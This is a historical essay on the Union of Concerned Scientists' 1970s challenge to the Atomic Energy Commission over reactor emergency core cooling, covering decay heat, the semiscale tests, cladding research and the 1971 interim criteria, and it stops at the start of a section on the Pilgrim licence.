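# The Union of Concerned Scientists' challenge to reactor safety regulators in the 1970s, and its use as a model for AI safety researchers

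## Reactor cooling and the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power

In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a small group with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that nobody had shown that the emergency cooling systems of American nuclear reactors would work. It made this argument at a national hearing as part of a coalition, drawing heavily on the government's own documents and experts. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), by two leading UCS members, puts the coalition at sixty citizens' groups. People study the case because a few outsiders made a regulator defend a technical judgement in public, and some now ask whether independent researchers could do the same to the companies that build artificial intelligence.

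### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

The plants in dispute were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. Their uranium fuel sits in bundles of long, thin zirconium-alloy tubes. The tube walls, called cladding, keep the radioactive products of fission in with the fuel. Uranium atoms give off heat as they split, and water pumped past the tubes carries that heat away to make steam for a turbine. The bundles make up the core, which sits inside a steel pressure vessel with walls several inches thick. A containment building surrounds the vessel as a sealed shell, meant to hold whatever escapes from it.

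Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing control rods into the core. They cannot stop the heat. The fragments of the split atoms are themselves radioactive, and they go on decaying and warming the fuel whatever anyone does with the rods. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power in the first moments after shutdown. A formula that the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published in 1948 gives a rough idea of how fast it falls:

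P = 0.066 × P₀ × [s^(−0.2) − (s + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the power before shutdown, s is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a core that has run steadily for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly a third of which becomes electricity, T is about 31.5 million. An hour after shutdown, s is 3,600, the first term in the brackets is 0.194, and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.066 gives a little over 1 per cent of full power, or 32 megawatts.

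| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water it can boil away each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 megawatts | 53 kg |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 megawatts | 14 kg |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 megawatts | 6 kg |

The last column assumes water already at boiling point and at atmospheric pressure. The formula is crude, and other estimates put the one-hour figure nearer 1.5 per cent. Either way, a reactor that has been off for a day still boils several hundred tonnes of water over the next day, and if the water supply stops, the fuel eventually melts.

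A loss-of-coolant accident is the most direct way for a reactor core to overheat. A pipe breaks, and the hot, pressurised water flashes to steam and rushes out, a phase that engineers call blowdown. The worst case they considered was a "double-ended" break, in which the largest pipe feeding the core snaps in two. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS), a set of pumps, tanks and pipes with spares for the important parts, then has to refill the vessel and cover the core again, a phase called reflood. Some designs spray water onto the core from above, and others flood it.

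The cooling water has to arrive in time because hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing more heat and hydrogen that can burn or explode. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle, so the tubes may shatter and the core may slump into a heap that water cannot cool properly. All this can start well below the temperature at which the cladding melts. Joseph Lieberman, who ran reactor safety research for the government, told colleagues in February 1968 that "the margin of safety for present designs is not large, at best". The remark appears in *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history that is hard on the regulator of the time even though its successor, today's nuclear regulator, sponsored the book.

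### One agency, two duties

That predecessor was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress created it in 1946, chiefly to make nuclear weapons, and in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also told it to encourage a private nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these functions proved incompatible in a single agency, and that the AEC slowly lost credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion first.

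AEC officials could have done all of this in good faith. They knew that one serious accident could end the industry, so much of the time making reactors safe also helped to promote them. The two goals conflicted when a safety measure cost money or delayed a licence, or when discussing a doubt publicly might frighten people. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, expressed the common view in 1955 when he worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

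Five commissioners appointed by the president ran the agency by majority vote and made its final decisions on licences, which could be appealed in the federal courts. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who was chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

The regulatory staff beneath them reviewed each application. It grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of around 7,000, and from 1963 it worked in a separate building eighteen miles from headquarters. The distance was partly meant to keep regulators away from promoters, but according to Walker, other offices also found it convenient to have the regulators isolated, few and overworked. The staff's head, a lawyer named Harold Price, saw his job as carrying out the commissioners' wishes. The Division of Reactor Development, not the regulatory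 staff, ran the safety experiments, and its main business was designing new reactors.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave an independent second opinion, but it could not grant or refuse a licence. Its fifteen members, mostly from universities and national laboratories, met for about three days a month. In 1957, after the AEC had approved an advanced reactor near Detroit despite the ACRS's reservations, Congress required the ACRS to review every plant and required the AEC to publish the committee's advice. The committee gave its advice in letters, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) contains six volumes of them.

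Congress supervised nuclear power through a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. It handled every atomic energy bill and, by the early 1960s, the AEC's whole budget. Its leading members wanted more nuclear power built sooner. Critics who disliked the AEC's answer therefore had no rival committee to complain to, and the AEC had nowhere else in Congress to turn if it fell out with the Joint Committee.

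Members of the public could challenge a nuclear plant during licensing. A power company needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later, so building could start before every technical question was settled. Each construction permit required a public hearing before a licensing board of one hearing examiner and two technical experts. By then the regulatory staff and the company had worked out their differences, and both supported the plant at the hearing. Unless an outside party joined the case as an intervenor, nobody argued against the plant, and an intervenor had to argue against both the company and the regulatory staff.

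### When containment stopped being a guarantee

For its first decade as a regulator, the AEC could credibly tell anyone who worried about a melted core that it might ruin the plant but the containment building would hold. The possible consequences if it did not hold were publicly known. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate by Brookhaven National Laboratory that a loss of coolant, followed by failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC replied that the probability was exceedingly low, but conceded that nobody knew what it was.

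Reactors then grew larger. In 1965 a Chicago utility applied to build a 715-megawatt (electrical) unit at its Dresden site, considerably larger than any plant the AEC had licensed. A year later the application for a second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, was for 916 megawatts, three times the size of the unit already there. Decay heat is proportional to power in the formula above, so a reactor three times as powerful produces three times the heat at every moment after shutdown. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings to match, which reduced the safety margin, because a building's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume.

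The larger mass of molten fuel could also melt through the pressure vessel and the concrete floor into the ground. Reactor engineers called this the "China syndrome", because the fuel would be heading down toward China. Molten fuel might also break the building open by setting off a steam explosion when it hit water, or by releasing gases that then exploded. Nobody could say precisely what would happen. But safety reviewers had treated a core melt and a breach of containment as separate events, and it now seemed that the first could cause the second.

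The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had begun to doubt containment a little earlier, because a pressure vessel might burst. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the committee's letter to Seaborg, its chairman W. D. Manly pointed out that containment designers generally assumed such a rupture could not happen. Manly agreed that it was very unlikely but asked for precautions in future designs. The AEC published its own statement alongside the letter, which it had never done before, and industry was furious. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," one unnamed representative complained. The quarrel over the burden of proof continued for years, though by the early 1970s the critics were the ones complaining about it.

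When the committee took up core melting in the summer of 1966, neither manufacturer had a proven remedy. General Electric relied on preventing a melt and agreed to add a core flooding system at Dresden. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel but did not claim it as a primary safeguard. The committee decided to approve both plants with better emergency cooling and to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter. The draft called for about two years of research and design work on more reliable emergency cooling and on reactors that could survive a melt if the cooling failed.

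The committee never sent that letter. Price saw the draft and passed it to the commissioners, who asked the committee on 8 September 1966 to hold it back. Public opposition to Indian Point had started to form, and the commissioners feared that people would misunderstand it. Seaborg offered a task force instead. Several committee members objected, with reason, that they had voted for the two plants on the understanding that the letter would be sent. They eventually gave way, partly because they thought the task force was a good idea and partly because they did not want to look like enemies of nuclear power.

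William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a former member of the advisory committee, led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories or research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned in December 1966 that a group with this membership might produce an overly optimistic report. The task force took a year to deliver the answer that the AEC had wanted in two months.

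The AEC published the report in October 1967. It included the first official public admission that containment might fail after a loss of coolant. The task force wrote that if the emergency cooling did not work and much of the core melted, existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the building would hold. After a full break of the largest pipe with no effective cooling, the molten material could get through the building in a few hours to a few days.

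Safety therefore now depended on the ECCS. The task force declared that existing systems, if properly designed, were good enough to rely on, and recommended more research for additional assurance. Its claim that the systems were reliable was the weak part of the argument, because the evidence came from small laboratory experiments and nobody had tested an emergency cooling system on a reactor that was losing its water. Ergen and a minority of the members thought that many of the conclusions "represent judgments rather than solid fact". They considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea after the others agreed to some changes in the text.

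Seaborg remarked that the findings would "cause some excitement", and the AEC tried to keep that to a minimum. At its urging, the task force added passages stressing how carefully engineers designed reactors and how unlikely severe accidents were. The staff drafted several press releases, some of which summarized the report properly. The commissioners chose the least informative, which called the study "of great value to the Commission" and gave no hint of its contents. They also withdrew the report's number in the AEC's main technical series, which made it harder to order. Walker's account of this draws on the agency's own files. Anyone who knew to ask could read the 226-page report in the AEC's Public Document Room, so it was not secret, but few people outside the field would have known to ask.

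The agency's regulatory staff thought Ergen's group was too optimistic about emergency cooling and told the advisory committee, "Existing test data fall short of covering these areas adequately." The committee complained to Seaborg in February 1968 that it had asked how to improve designs and had received very little on the subject. So the regulator's own experts had written down UCS's main doubt three years before UCS raised it. They kept approving plants because they judged a serious accident very unlikely and expected experiments to fill the gap.

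### Why the main experiment kept slipping

They were counting on tests at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a 50-megawatt (thermal) reactor at the AEC's testing station in Idaho. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it did not expect to run the decisive tests, with real nuclear fuel, before late 1974. Meanwhile, power companies had ordered dozens of large reactors.

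One problem was management. Phillips Petroleum held the contract, and Milton Shaw, the head of the Division of Reactor Development, complained in 1968 that the company had not recruited the engineers it needed or shown much interest in the job. An AEC report called its performance "far short of being adequate". Phillips denied that there was a serious problem. It soon handed the main responsibility to the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, in which it kept a minority share.

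The AEC had also changed the purpose of LOFT, which began as a plan to let a core melt and observe what happened. In 1967, once public safety depended on emergency cooling, the AEC turned it into a test of whether emergency cooling worked. This was the right decision, and both the regulators and Shaw's division agreed with it, but the redesign almost stopped construction for two years.

Shaw's quality standards added more delay. He wanted LOFT built as carefully as a commercial plant, so that a bad weld or faulty valve would not spoil the results, and so that the project would help establish standards for the industry. Shaw estimated that a nuclear plant needed to meet as many as 5,000 engineering standards, but professional bodies had written only about 100 that applied specifically to reactors. Phillips replied that it was building LOFT in order to put it through an accident, and that commercial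 standards would cause long delays for little benefit. Shaw prevailed, but in hindsight Phillips had a point, because somewhat rougher results in 1970 would have been more useful to licensing officials than clean results years later.

The cost of the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes also had the Bureau of the Budget looking for savings everywhere. It asked the AEC why safety research should cost more each year when the agency was licensing large numbers of reactors that it had already judged to be safe. The AEC replied that these licences were construction permits, not permission to operate, and that many safety issues "remain to be resolved or to be better understood", but it did not say this as plainly to the public.

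The Bureau refused the increases, so Shaw had to choose what to fund. The commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted rapid progress on the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and the breeder also had safety questions. Shaw moved money to breeder safety, which received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971, a cut of roughly a quarter before inflation, while the light-water plants were being built. LOFT's allocation rose, but so did its costs. The cuts fell mostly on other experiments, including some meant to support LOFT, and the Idaho contractor laid off researchers. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delay and puts more weight on the commissioners, who never treated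 the tests as urgent.

The manufacturers did not treat the safety research as urgent either. At a meeting in February 1968 their representatives described current designs as "adequately safe without further major R&D", and one predicted that companies would put reactors in populated areas before any of the results came in. The manufacturers thought the AEC should pay for any further research that it and its advisers wanted.

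The industry's case had some merit. In a letter to Shaw, its trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum (1967), objected to the effort going into very improbable accidents and argued that adding equipment to deal with them might make plants less safe. But it also asked for quick, rough experiments to find out whether the safety systems in current plants had any inadequacies, and it wanted the AEC to state what evidence would be enough. Theodore Rockwell, who wrote the letter, noted that after years of research on the reaction between zirconium and steam, there was still no accepted way to estimate its extent when judging a containment design. A regulator that cannot say what evidence it requires makes the process hard for applicants and has little basis for claiming that their evidence is sufficient.

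The advisory committee's staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. Raymond Fraley, the committee's executive secretary, wrote in March 1967, "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be ..." The regulatory staff took a position between the two. It badly wanted the test results but did not control the programme that would produce them, and it saw no reason to stop issuing permits while it waited. Edson Case, who ran its reactor standards division, said that one could always extrapolate from existing plants to larger ones, and that the real question was how much confidence to place in the extrapolation.

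LOFT was still years away, so the closest thing to a trial of emergency cooling was a set of preliminary "semiscale" tests, also in Idaho. They used a small model of a reactor's cooling circuit with an electrically heated core. Phillips had planned to finish the tests by July 1969, but they were still under way in late 1970, when the emergency water did not behave as the calculations had predicted.

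## The failed cooling tests and the interim rules, 1970–71

In the summer of 1970, experiments at the safety laboratories suggested that a reactor core could get hotter after a pipe break than engineers had believed, and that emergency water might take longer to cover it. In November and December, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation ran four semiscale tests, in which it drained a small, electrically heated model through a break and then injected emergency water. According to Walker, about 90 per cent of that water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

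### How the model lost its water

The model imitated a pressurised-water reactor, the type that keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Its vessel held 120 electric heating rods instead of uranium fuel, and each rod had a heated section nine inches long. A single loop of pipe carried water out of the vessel, through a steam generator and a pump, and back in. The engineers brought the water to about 2,290 pounds per square inch, roughly the pressure in a power reactor, and burst a metal disc to open a hole in the inlet pipe. Once the pressure in the vessel had dropped far enough, a valve opened and compressed nitrogen pushed in cooler water from an accumulator, a kind of tank that commercial plants also used.

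Olson (1972), in *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report*, gives timings for three tests on this single-loop model, two with emergency water and one without. In the first, emergency water began to flow nine seconds after the break from a tank holding about 74 litres, enough to cover the small core. By then most of the original water had gone, and steam was rushing backwards, down through the core and out towards the broken inlet pipe. The emergency water entered beside the steam's path, and for eight to ten seconds the steam swept most of the incoming water out of the break.

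As the flow of steam slackened, water began to collect at the bottom of the vessel. It reached about 34 kilograms, which was too little to touch the bottom of the core but enough to block the steam's way out. About twice a second, pressure built up until the steam pushed the water aside and escaped, and the water fell back. Olson calls this "chugging" and thinks the same build-up of pressure eventually drove out nearly all the water that had collected. Across the core as a whole, the rods were no cooler than in the test with no emergency water.

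The engineers had suspected a simpler explanation. In two earlier tests the nitrogen had followed the water into the vessel and might have blown the water out. So in the first of Olson's tests they shut off most of the gas as soon as the tank was empty. In the second they shut it off slightly before the tank was empty, so that no gas got into the vessel, and added a bypass pipe to stop water at the low point of the loop from trapping steam. The vessel still lost nearly all its emergency water.

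### What the tests could and could not show

None of this proved that a real reactor would behave the same way. Aerojet Nuclear Company's *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*, which covers the first test with emergency water, warns that the differences between model and reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation". Olson repeats the warning.

The most important difference was probably that the test system had only one loop, while a commercial plant had two to four. If one pipe broke in a commercial plant, emergency water could still reach the core through the other loops, and steam had other ways to escape. The heated core was a sixteenth as long as a real one, which was 144 inches. The hole in Olson's tests was only a tenth of the pipe's cross-section, whereas regulators worried most about a complete break of the largest pipe. The engineers also cut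 the power when the rods reached 900°F (480°C), far below the temperatures at which cladding fails, so the tests could not show how much damage a hotter core would suffer.

Small models also have too much hot metal for the amount of water in them, and the metal boils the water into steam. Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues (1974), in *ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry*, put the excess at about tenfold in the passage that carries water down to the bottom of a later semiscale vessel. That model had two loops, one intact and one broken. When the engineers injected water directly into the bottom of its vessel, the water stayed there.

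But semiscale's purpose was to check the computer programs that predicted what water and steam would do after a pipe break, not to prove that emergency cooling worked, and the programs had not predicted this result. Manufacturers and regulators had no other way to judge a full-sized plant, because nobody was going to break the main pipe of a working reactor. A program that was wrong about a nine-inch core with one loop might also be wrong about a twelve-foot core with four. A scientist who worked on the tests said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, a short history by Idaho National Laboratory, which now runs the site, says that engineers revised the assumed safety margins downwards.

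### Bad news about the cladding

Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee were heating fuel cladding to see how it would hold up. Their results in early 1971 were also worse than the industry's figures.

One problem was that hot cladding can swell, and if neighbouring tubes swell enough they close the gaps through which the emergency water has to pass. Industry experiments had put the limit on swelling at 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found that it might exceed 100 per cent.

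The other was brittleness. Manufacturers claimed that the cladding would not fail as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F (1,480°C). At Oak Ridge, the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,370°C), and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F (1,070°C). Time mattered as well as temperature, so no single temperature could serve as the safety limit. Embrittlement did not look like a major problem if the emergency water arrived promptly, but the semiscale tests had put that in doubt.

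### The regulators look for an answer

Early in 1971 Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, set up a task force of senior staff to review unsettled safety questions. In March he told it to put emergency cooling first and to write a paper within a month on the methods used to predict how the cooling systems would perform. He also told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that his staff had no settled position on emergency cooling. Several plants were awaiting permits or licences, and the staff doubted that it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that their emergency cooling was adequate.

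"Reasonable assurance" was the legal standard for licensing a plant. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a case about a later attempt to shut plants down, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit explained that the law required the AEC to find "adequate protection" of public health and safety before licensing a plant to operate. The AEC had long interpreted this to mean reasonable assurance, and the Supreme Court had accepted that interpretation. Staff who could not offer reasonable assurance had no proper basis for recommending a licence.

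Stephen Hanauer chaired the task force. He had been a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee and a chairman of the advisory committee, and since 1970 he had been Price's technical adviser. On 22 March he met Andrew Pressesky, who handled nuclear safety in Milton Shaw's reactor development division, and told him that "we have some real safety problems". Hanauer had just learned that the Idaho contractor was about to lay off people who could work on them. Pressesky confirmed that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs by the end of the fiscal year unless more money turned up. The contractor had also taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. When Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?", Pressesky mentioned the cladding.

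The task force reviewed the computer programs with help from Idaho, and it was soon clear that a month would not be enough. Most members concluded that the work generally confirmed that the designs erred on the side of safety. Others thought the programs were ambiguous, unproven and unreliable on key questions, and that only more experiments could show whether they applied to real plants. More discussion probably could not have settled this, because the two groups were looking at the same calculations and disagreed about how far to trust them when experiments had not checked them. The task force was still working from a draft of its technical report in November 1971.

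### Keeping the results quiet

Price did not want any public discussion of the semiscale tests until the task force reported. The results were preliminary and the model was crude, and he reasonably worried that publicity would delay licensing. Opponents of nuclear plants were already raising emergency cooling in licensing cases, and five applications were ready for a decision, with dozens more behind them.

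The AEC went much further than holding back an unfinished analysis. It did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its usual ally in Congress, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. The committee was then planning hearings on slow licensing, which it had been complaining about, so the AEC was withholding one of its best explanations for further delay.

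The tests did not stay secret for long. Rumours about them had circulated among scientists since mid-February, when a researcher at a reactor safety meeting described new budget cuts and appealed to industry for money. Then two members of the Joint Committee heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. On 27 April Seaborg hurriedly wrote to Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, disclosing that safety margins "may not be as large as those predicted previously", that a task force was investigating, and that some licences would be late. The AEC gave the committee more details in private.

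After the committee released Seaborg's letter, intervenors, other critics and the industry demanded the full results. One industry official asked how companies could "tell the public and our customers what is going on" when the AEC had identified the problem and would not discuss it. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the semiscale tests on its front page and suggested that the resulting delays could cause a national power shortage.

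The day after the newspaper story, the AEC issued a press release emphasising that a loss-of-coolant accident was very unlikely, that emergency cooling was one safety system among many, and that the model did not accurately represent a plant. All of this was true, but the AEC could have said it in February, and after the story it sounded like an excuse. Some opponents called for the country's eleven operating nuclear plants to shut down until the question was settled. Edward David, President Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Seaborg questioning whether the AEC's safety research was adequate.

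Walker observes that critics could now reverse the budget office's old question and ask why the AEC was licensing plants if it still needed safety research. Seaborg telephoned the budget office on this subject for the first time, asking for money "on a crash basis because we have run into some problems". He got an extra $2 million. George Kavanagh, the AEC official to whom Shaw reported, thought the work needed another $30 million or $40 million.

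### The interim criteria

The commissioners decided in early June not to wait for the task force to finish. Instead they would issue provisional rules based on its preliminary findings. The advisory committee gave its comments on 17 June, on a draft that bore the same date, and the AEC announced the interim criteria two days later. They took effect at once. An owner had to calculate what would happen to the core in a loss-of-coolant accident and show that:

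1. the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C);
2. no more than 1 per cent of the cladding would react with water or steam;
3. the core would cool down while it still had a shape that water could flow through, and before the cladding became brittle enough to break;
4. the system would go on removing decay heat for as long as the radioactivity left in the core made this necessary.

The ceiling of 2,300°F was well below the 2,700°F that manufacturers had defended, but above the 1,950°F at which Oak Ridge had seen cladding turn brittle after 35 minutes. A core could therefore be damaged below the ceiling if it stayed hot long enough. The third criterion was supposed to prevent this, but it gave no numerical time limit.

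The rules also prescribed parts of the calculation. Owners had to assume that any emergency water injected during blowdown, while the original coolant was still rushing out, would bypass the core and be lost. This assumption came directly from the semiscale tests. In Olson's tests all the emergency water had gone in during blowdown, so the AEC could accept the result and still conclude that full-sized plants were safe. It estimated that a plant would lose a quarter to a third of its emergency water this way and that the rest would enter the vessel after the pressure had fallen.

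The standard was somewhat circular because it applied to the *calculated* course of an accident, so a reactor's owner proved compliance with the same kind of computer program that the tests had called into question. The AEC tried to address this by approving particular calculations, called evaluation models, and building pessimistic assumptions into them. Those assumptions made the results more cautious, but nobody could yet check the results against a realistic experiment.

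Plants licensed to operate before 1968 had more rudimentary emergency cooling, and their owners had until 1 July 1974 to improve it. In July 1971 the staff prepared letters to the owners of seven of these plants. In its letter to Pacific Gas and Electric about the Humboldt Bay plant in California, the AEC asked for an analysis by January 1972 and, if the plant fell short, a programme of improvements by that July. In the meantime the company had to propose extra inspections of the cooling system and at least two different ways of detecting leaks. This was a sensible stopgap, since operators who catch a leak early may prevent a pipe from breaking. Under the 1974 deadline, though, an old plant could run for three years before it had to meet the new standard.

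Operators of the newer and larger plants had three months to submit their analyses. Some would probably have to derate their reactors, or run them below full power, so that the core would hold less heat if an accident began. The expected cuts were 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida, and 2 per cent at Indian Point II in New York and the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* wrote that the prospect of derating "sent a shock wave through the industry". Other owners faced the cost of refuelling more often. Shaw thought the criteria were too strict, but the manufacturers' representatives did not find them unreasonable, and the commissioners regarded the deratings as temporary.

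### Why the AEC did not wait

The AEC's official explanation for the criteria was technical. In a policy statement quoted by the D.C. Circuit, it said that they gave "immediate effect" to standards based on new information, including the semiscale tests. Walker concludes that the AEC issued them mainly for political reasons, because an agency concerned above all with the technical problem could have waited for more data.

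The timing supports his account. The Joint Committee's hearings on licensing were due to open on 22 June, three days after the announcement, and the AEC wanted a position before critics testified. The 29 people it chose its licensing boards from were also meeting in late June. Seaborg wrote of "an immediate problem to solve with respect to the attitudes of licensing boards", which might refuse to approve plants if nobody could tell them whether the cooling worked. More than fifty applications were under review, and utilities in several parts of the country were short of generating capacity.

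The White House was also involved. On 13 April, three weeks after Hanauer's meeting with Pressesky, Seaborg briefed Nixon's cabinet on nuclear power. Nixon joked that he had begun to worry about reactors when he saw how close the San Onofre plant was to his house in California. Seaborg told him that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". San Onofre was one of the seven older plants on the staff's list in July. On 4 June Nixon endorsed the fast breeder reactor as the country's best hope for clean, economical energy. He liked the technology, and he wanted the support of Chet Holifield, a breeder enthusiast on the Joint Committee who chaired the House committee that would consider Nixon's plan to reorganise the government. Nixon's staff became worried when CBS News presented his enthusiasm alongside complaints about semiscale, and the AEC had strong reason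 to want the subject closed.

Still, politics explains the timing of the criteria better than their content, because an agency that only wanted good publicity would not have chosen rules that threatened to cut power at named plants during a shortage. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) records that the committee, in its comments of 17 June, saw "an over-all gain" from the previous few months, because more people were working on the problem and had clearer goals. The committee supported publication but called the criteria "an interim solution only" and wanted the AEC to say publicly that emergency cooling systems needed further work.

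Price was more reassuring when he met the press on 19 June, saying that nobody could guarantee absolute safety but that he was "confident" the emergency systems would keep the core's temperature under control. People outside the agency had to take much of this on trust. On 3 June he had promised a Minnesota citizens' group the conclusions of the staff's review, and his letter of 12 July enclosed the press release and the policy statement.

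### The staff's case for a safety margin

Seaborg and Shaw did not think the technical problem was serious. Shaw said that people had "taken a little bit of data and made a big thing out of it". The regulatory staff took the tests more seriously but did not believe they had exposed a basic flaw in the designs.

The staff made several pessimistic assumptions in its calculations. It assumed that the largest pipe would snap in two, which was very unlikely. It did not count any emergency water injected during blowdown, and it treated every fuel rod as equally hot, although many rods in a real core would be cooler. If an accident was milder than assumed on any of these points, the core would stay cooler than predicted. Emergency systems also delivered more water, faster, than those of five years earlier, and had more backup equipment. Other experiments, on core sprays and on how heat passes from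 fuel to water, had come out roughly as predicted, though by the autumn some of the staff's own experts were questioning the heat-transfer tests. As a last resort, the AEC could order a plant to run at lower power.

An unnamed staff member told *Science* magazine that, until the research was finished, the staff would have to make decisions "with a certain lesser degree of cheerfulness". The staff member was honestly describing ordinary engineering practice, in which people who lack data assume the worst and leave room for error.

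The advisory committee accepted the argument with reservations. In January 1972 it wrote that some provisions of the criteria were clearly conservative and others "may not be conservative", but that on balance the criteria were cautious enough for interim use in plants like those it had already reviewed. It said more powerful cores would need larger margins. The committee was particularly concerned about steam binding, in which steam from the hot core cannot escape fast enough and its pressure holds back the rising water. It wanted manufacturers to design this out of future plants, even those whose designs already met the criteria.

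Pessimistic assumptions give good protection when engineers understand an accident and are unsure only of the numbers, but they help much less when the calculation omits something important. Until a few months earlier, the calculations had not shown steam throwing the emergency water out of the vessel. The staff had now allowed for that effect, but it could not know whether the calculations omitted others, or show that its margin was large enough to cover them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was already contesting the licence for a plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts, published its own assessment in July.

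## The Union of Concerned Scientists enters the dispute, 1971

The group behind this assessment was tiny, led by a particle physicist and an economist. Two years earlier, UCS had several hundred supporters and focused on the military use of science.

### From weapons to reactors

In the autumn of 1968, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were angry about the Vietnam War asked physics professors to join their new protest group. The MIT physicist Henry Kendall recalled in an interview with Finn Aaserud, *Henry Kendall* (1986), that the professors thought the students too radical and doubted their group would last, so they formed their own, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). UCS held its first public events around 4 March 1969, and some of its members went to Washington to testify in the debate over anti-ballistic missiles. Kurt Gottfried, a visiting theorist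 from Cornell and Kendall's former room-mate, did much of the organising. The UCS obituary *Dr. Kurt Gottfried, Renowned Physicist and Co-Founder* gives his motive as fear of what unchecked military use of science might do to civilisation.

Kendall stayed out of the arms debate at first. He belonged to JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists who advised the Defense Department part-time, and his security clearances made it awkward to discuss weapons in public. So he took charge of the environmental side of UCS, which signed up about 300 people. At JASON, he had worked on a technical scheme for the war in Vietnam and came to believe that the group's efforts there had achieved almost nothing. He had also seen the government disregard good advice about a supersonic airliner. He concluded that insiders could improve a project but seldom change a policy.

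Most supporters lost interest within about eighteen months, and the weapons work stopped. The few people left on the environmental side studied air pollution rules and meat packing in Massachusetts, and publicised the poor condition of the state's Department of Public Health. Through these local projects they developed a routine of writing a technical study, calling a press conference and then testifying. One member also looked at reactor safety in 1969 or 1970, but little came of it.

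### Who did the work, and who paid

Daniel Ford revived the subject in the early spring of 1971. He was a recent Harvard graduate (class of 1970, according to Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*) who worked at a research centre under the economist Wassily Leontief. While studying the economics of pollution, he came across worrying information about nuclear safety and decided to contest the licence for the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He lacked the necessary knowledge of physics and engineering, so he approached Kendall and James MacKenzie, another physicist at MIT. Kendall said on the second day of his interview with Aaserud that he and Ford soon found they worked well together. By early 1972 the two of them were more or less the whole of UCS.

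Kendall had spent his career on experiments in nuclear and particle physics, not on reactor engineering. He would share the 1990 Nobel Prize for scattering electrons from protons, work that produced the first solid evidence of quarks. The group did have a graduate student in nuclear engineering, the training that Kendall and Ford most obviously lacked, but he withdrew after learning that a critic would have no future in the field.

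The group had about four months between its first meeting and its first report. That was little time to learn a new field, but the dispute involved only part of reactor engineering: what steam and water do in a hot vessel, how heated metal behaves, and whether a small experiment supports a calculation about a large reactor. An experimental physicist has useful training for the last question, but is less likely to know how a commercial plant differs from the model or where its designers have left a margin. Kendall at first assumed that the regulators and manufacturers did not know about the problem and needed to be told. In fact, the regulatory staff and the advisory committee had been writing to each other about it for years.

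The members worked at home in their spare time, with almost no funding. They borrowed a copying machine at the Audubon Society, a conservation group, and paid reproduction bills of $60 or so themselves. Larger donations came only during the national hearing, first from a few individuals, notably a woman in New York, and later from foundations. Kendall came from one of the wealthiest families in New England, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kendall, Henry*. There is no evidence that he financed the 1971 reports, but an established physicist with family money risked far less by offending the nuclear industry than a graduate student would have.

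### The Pilgrim licence

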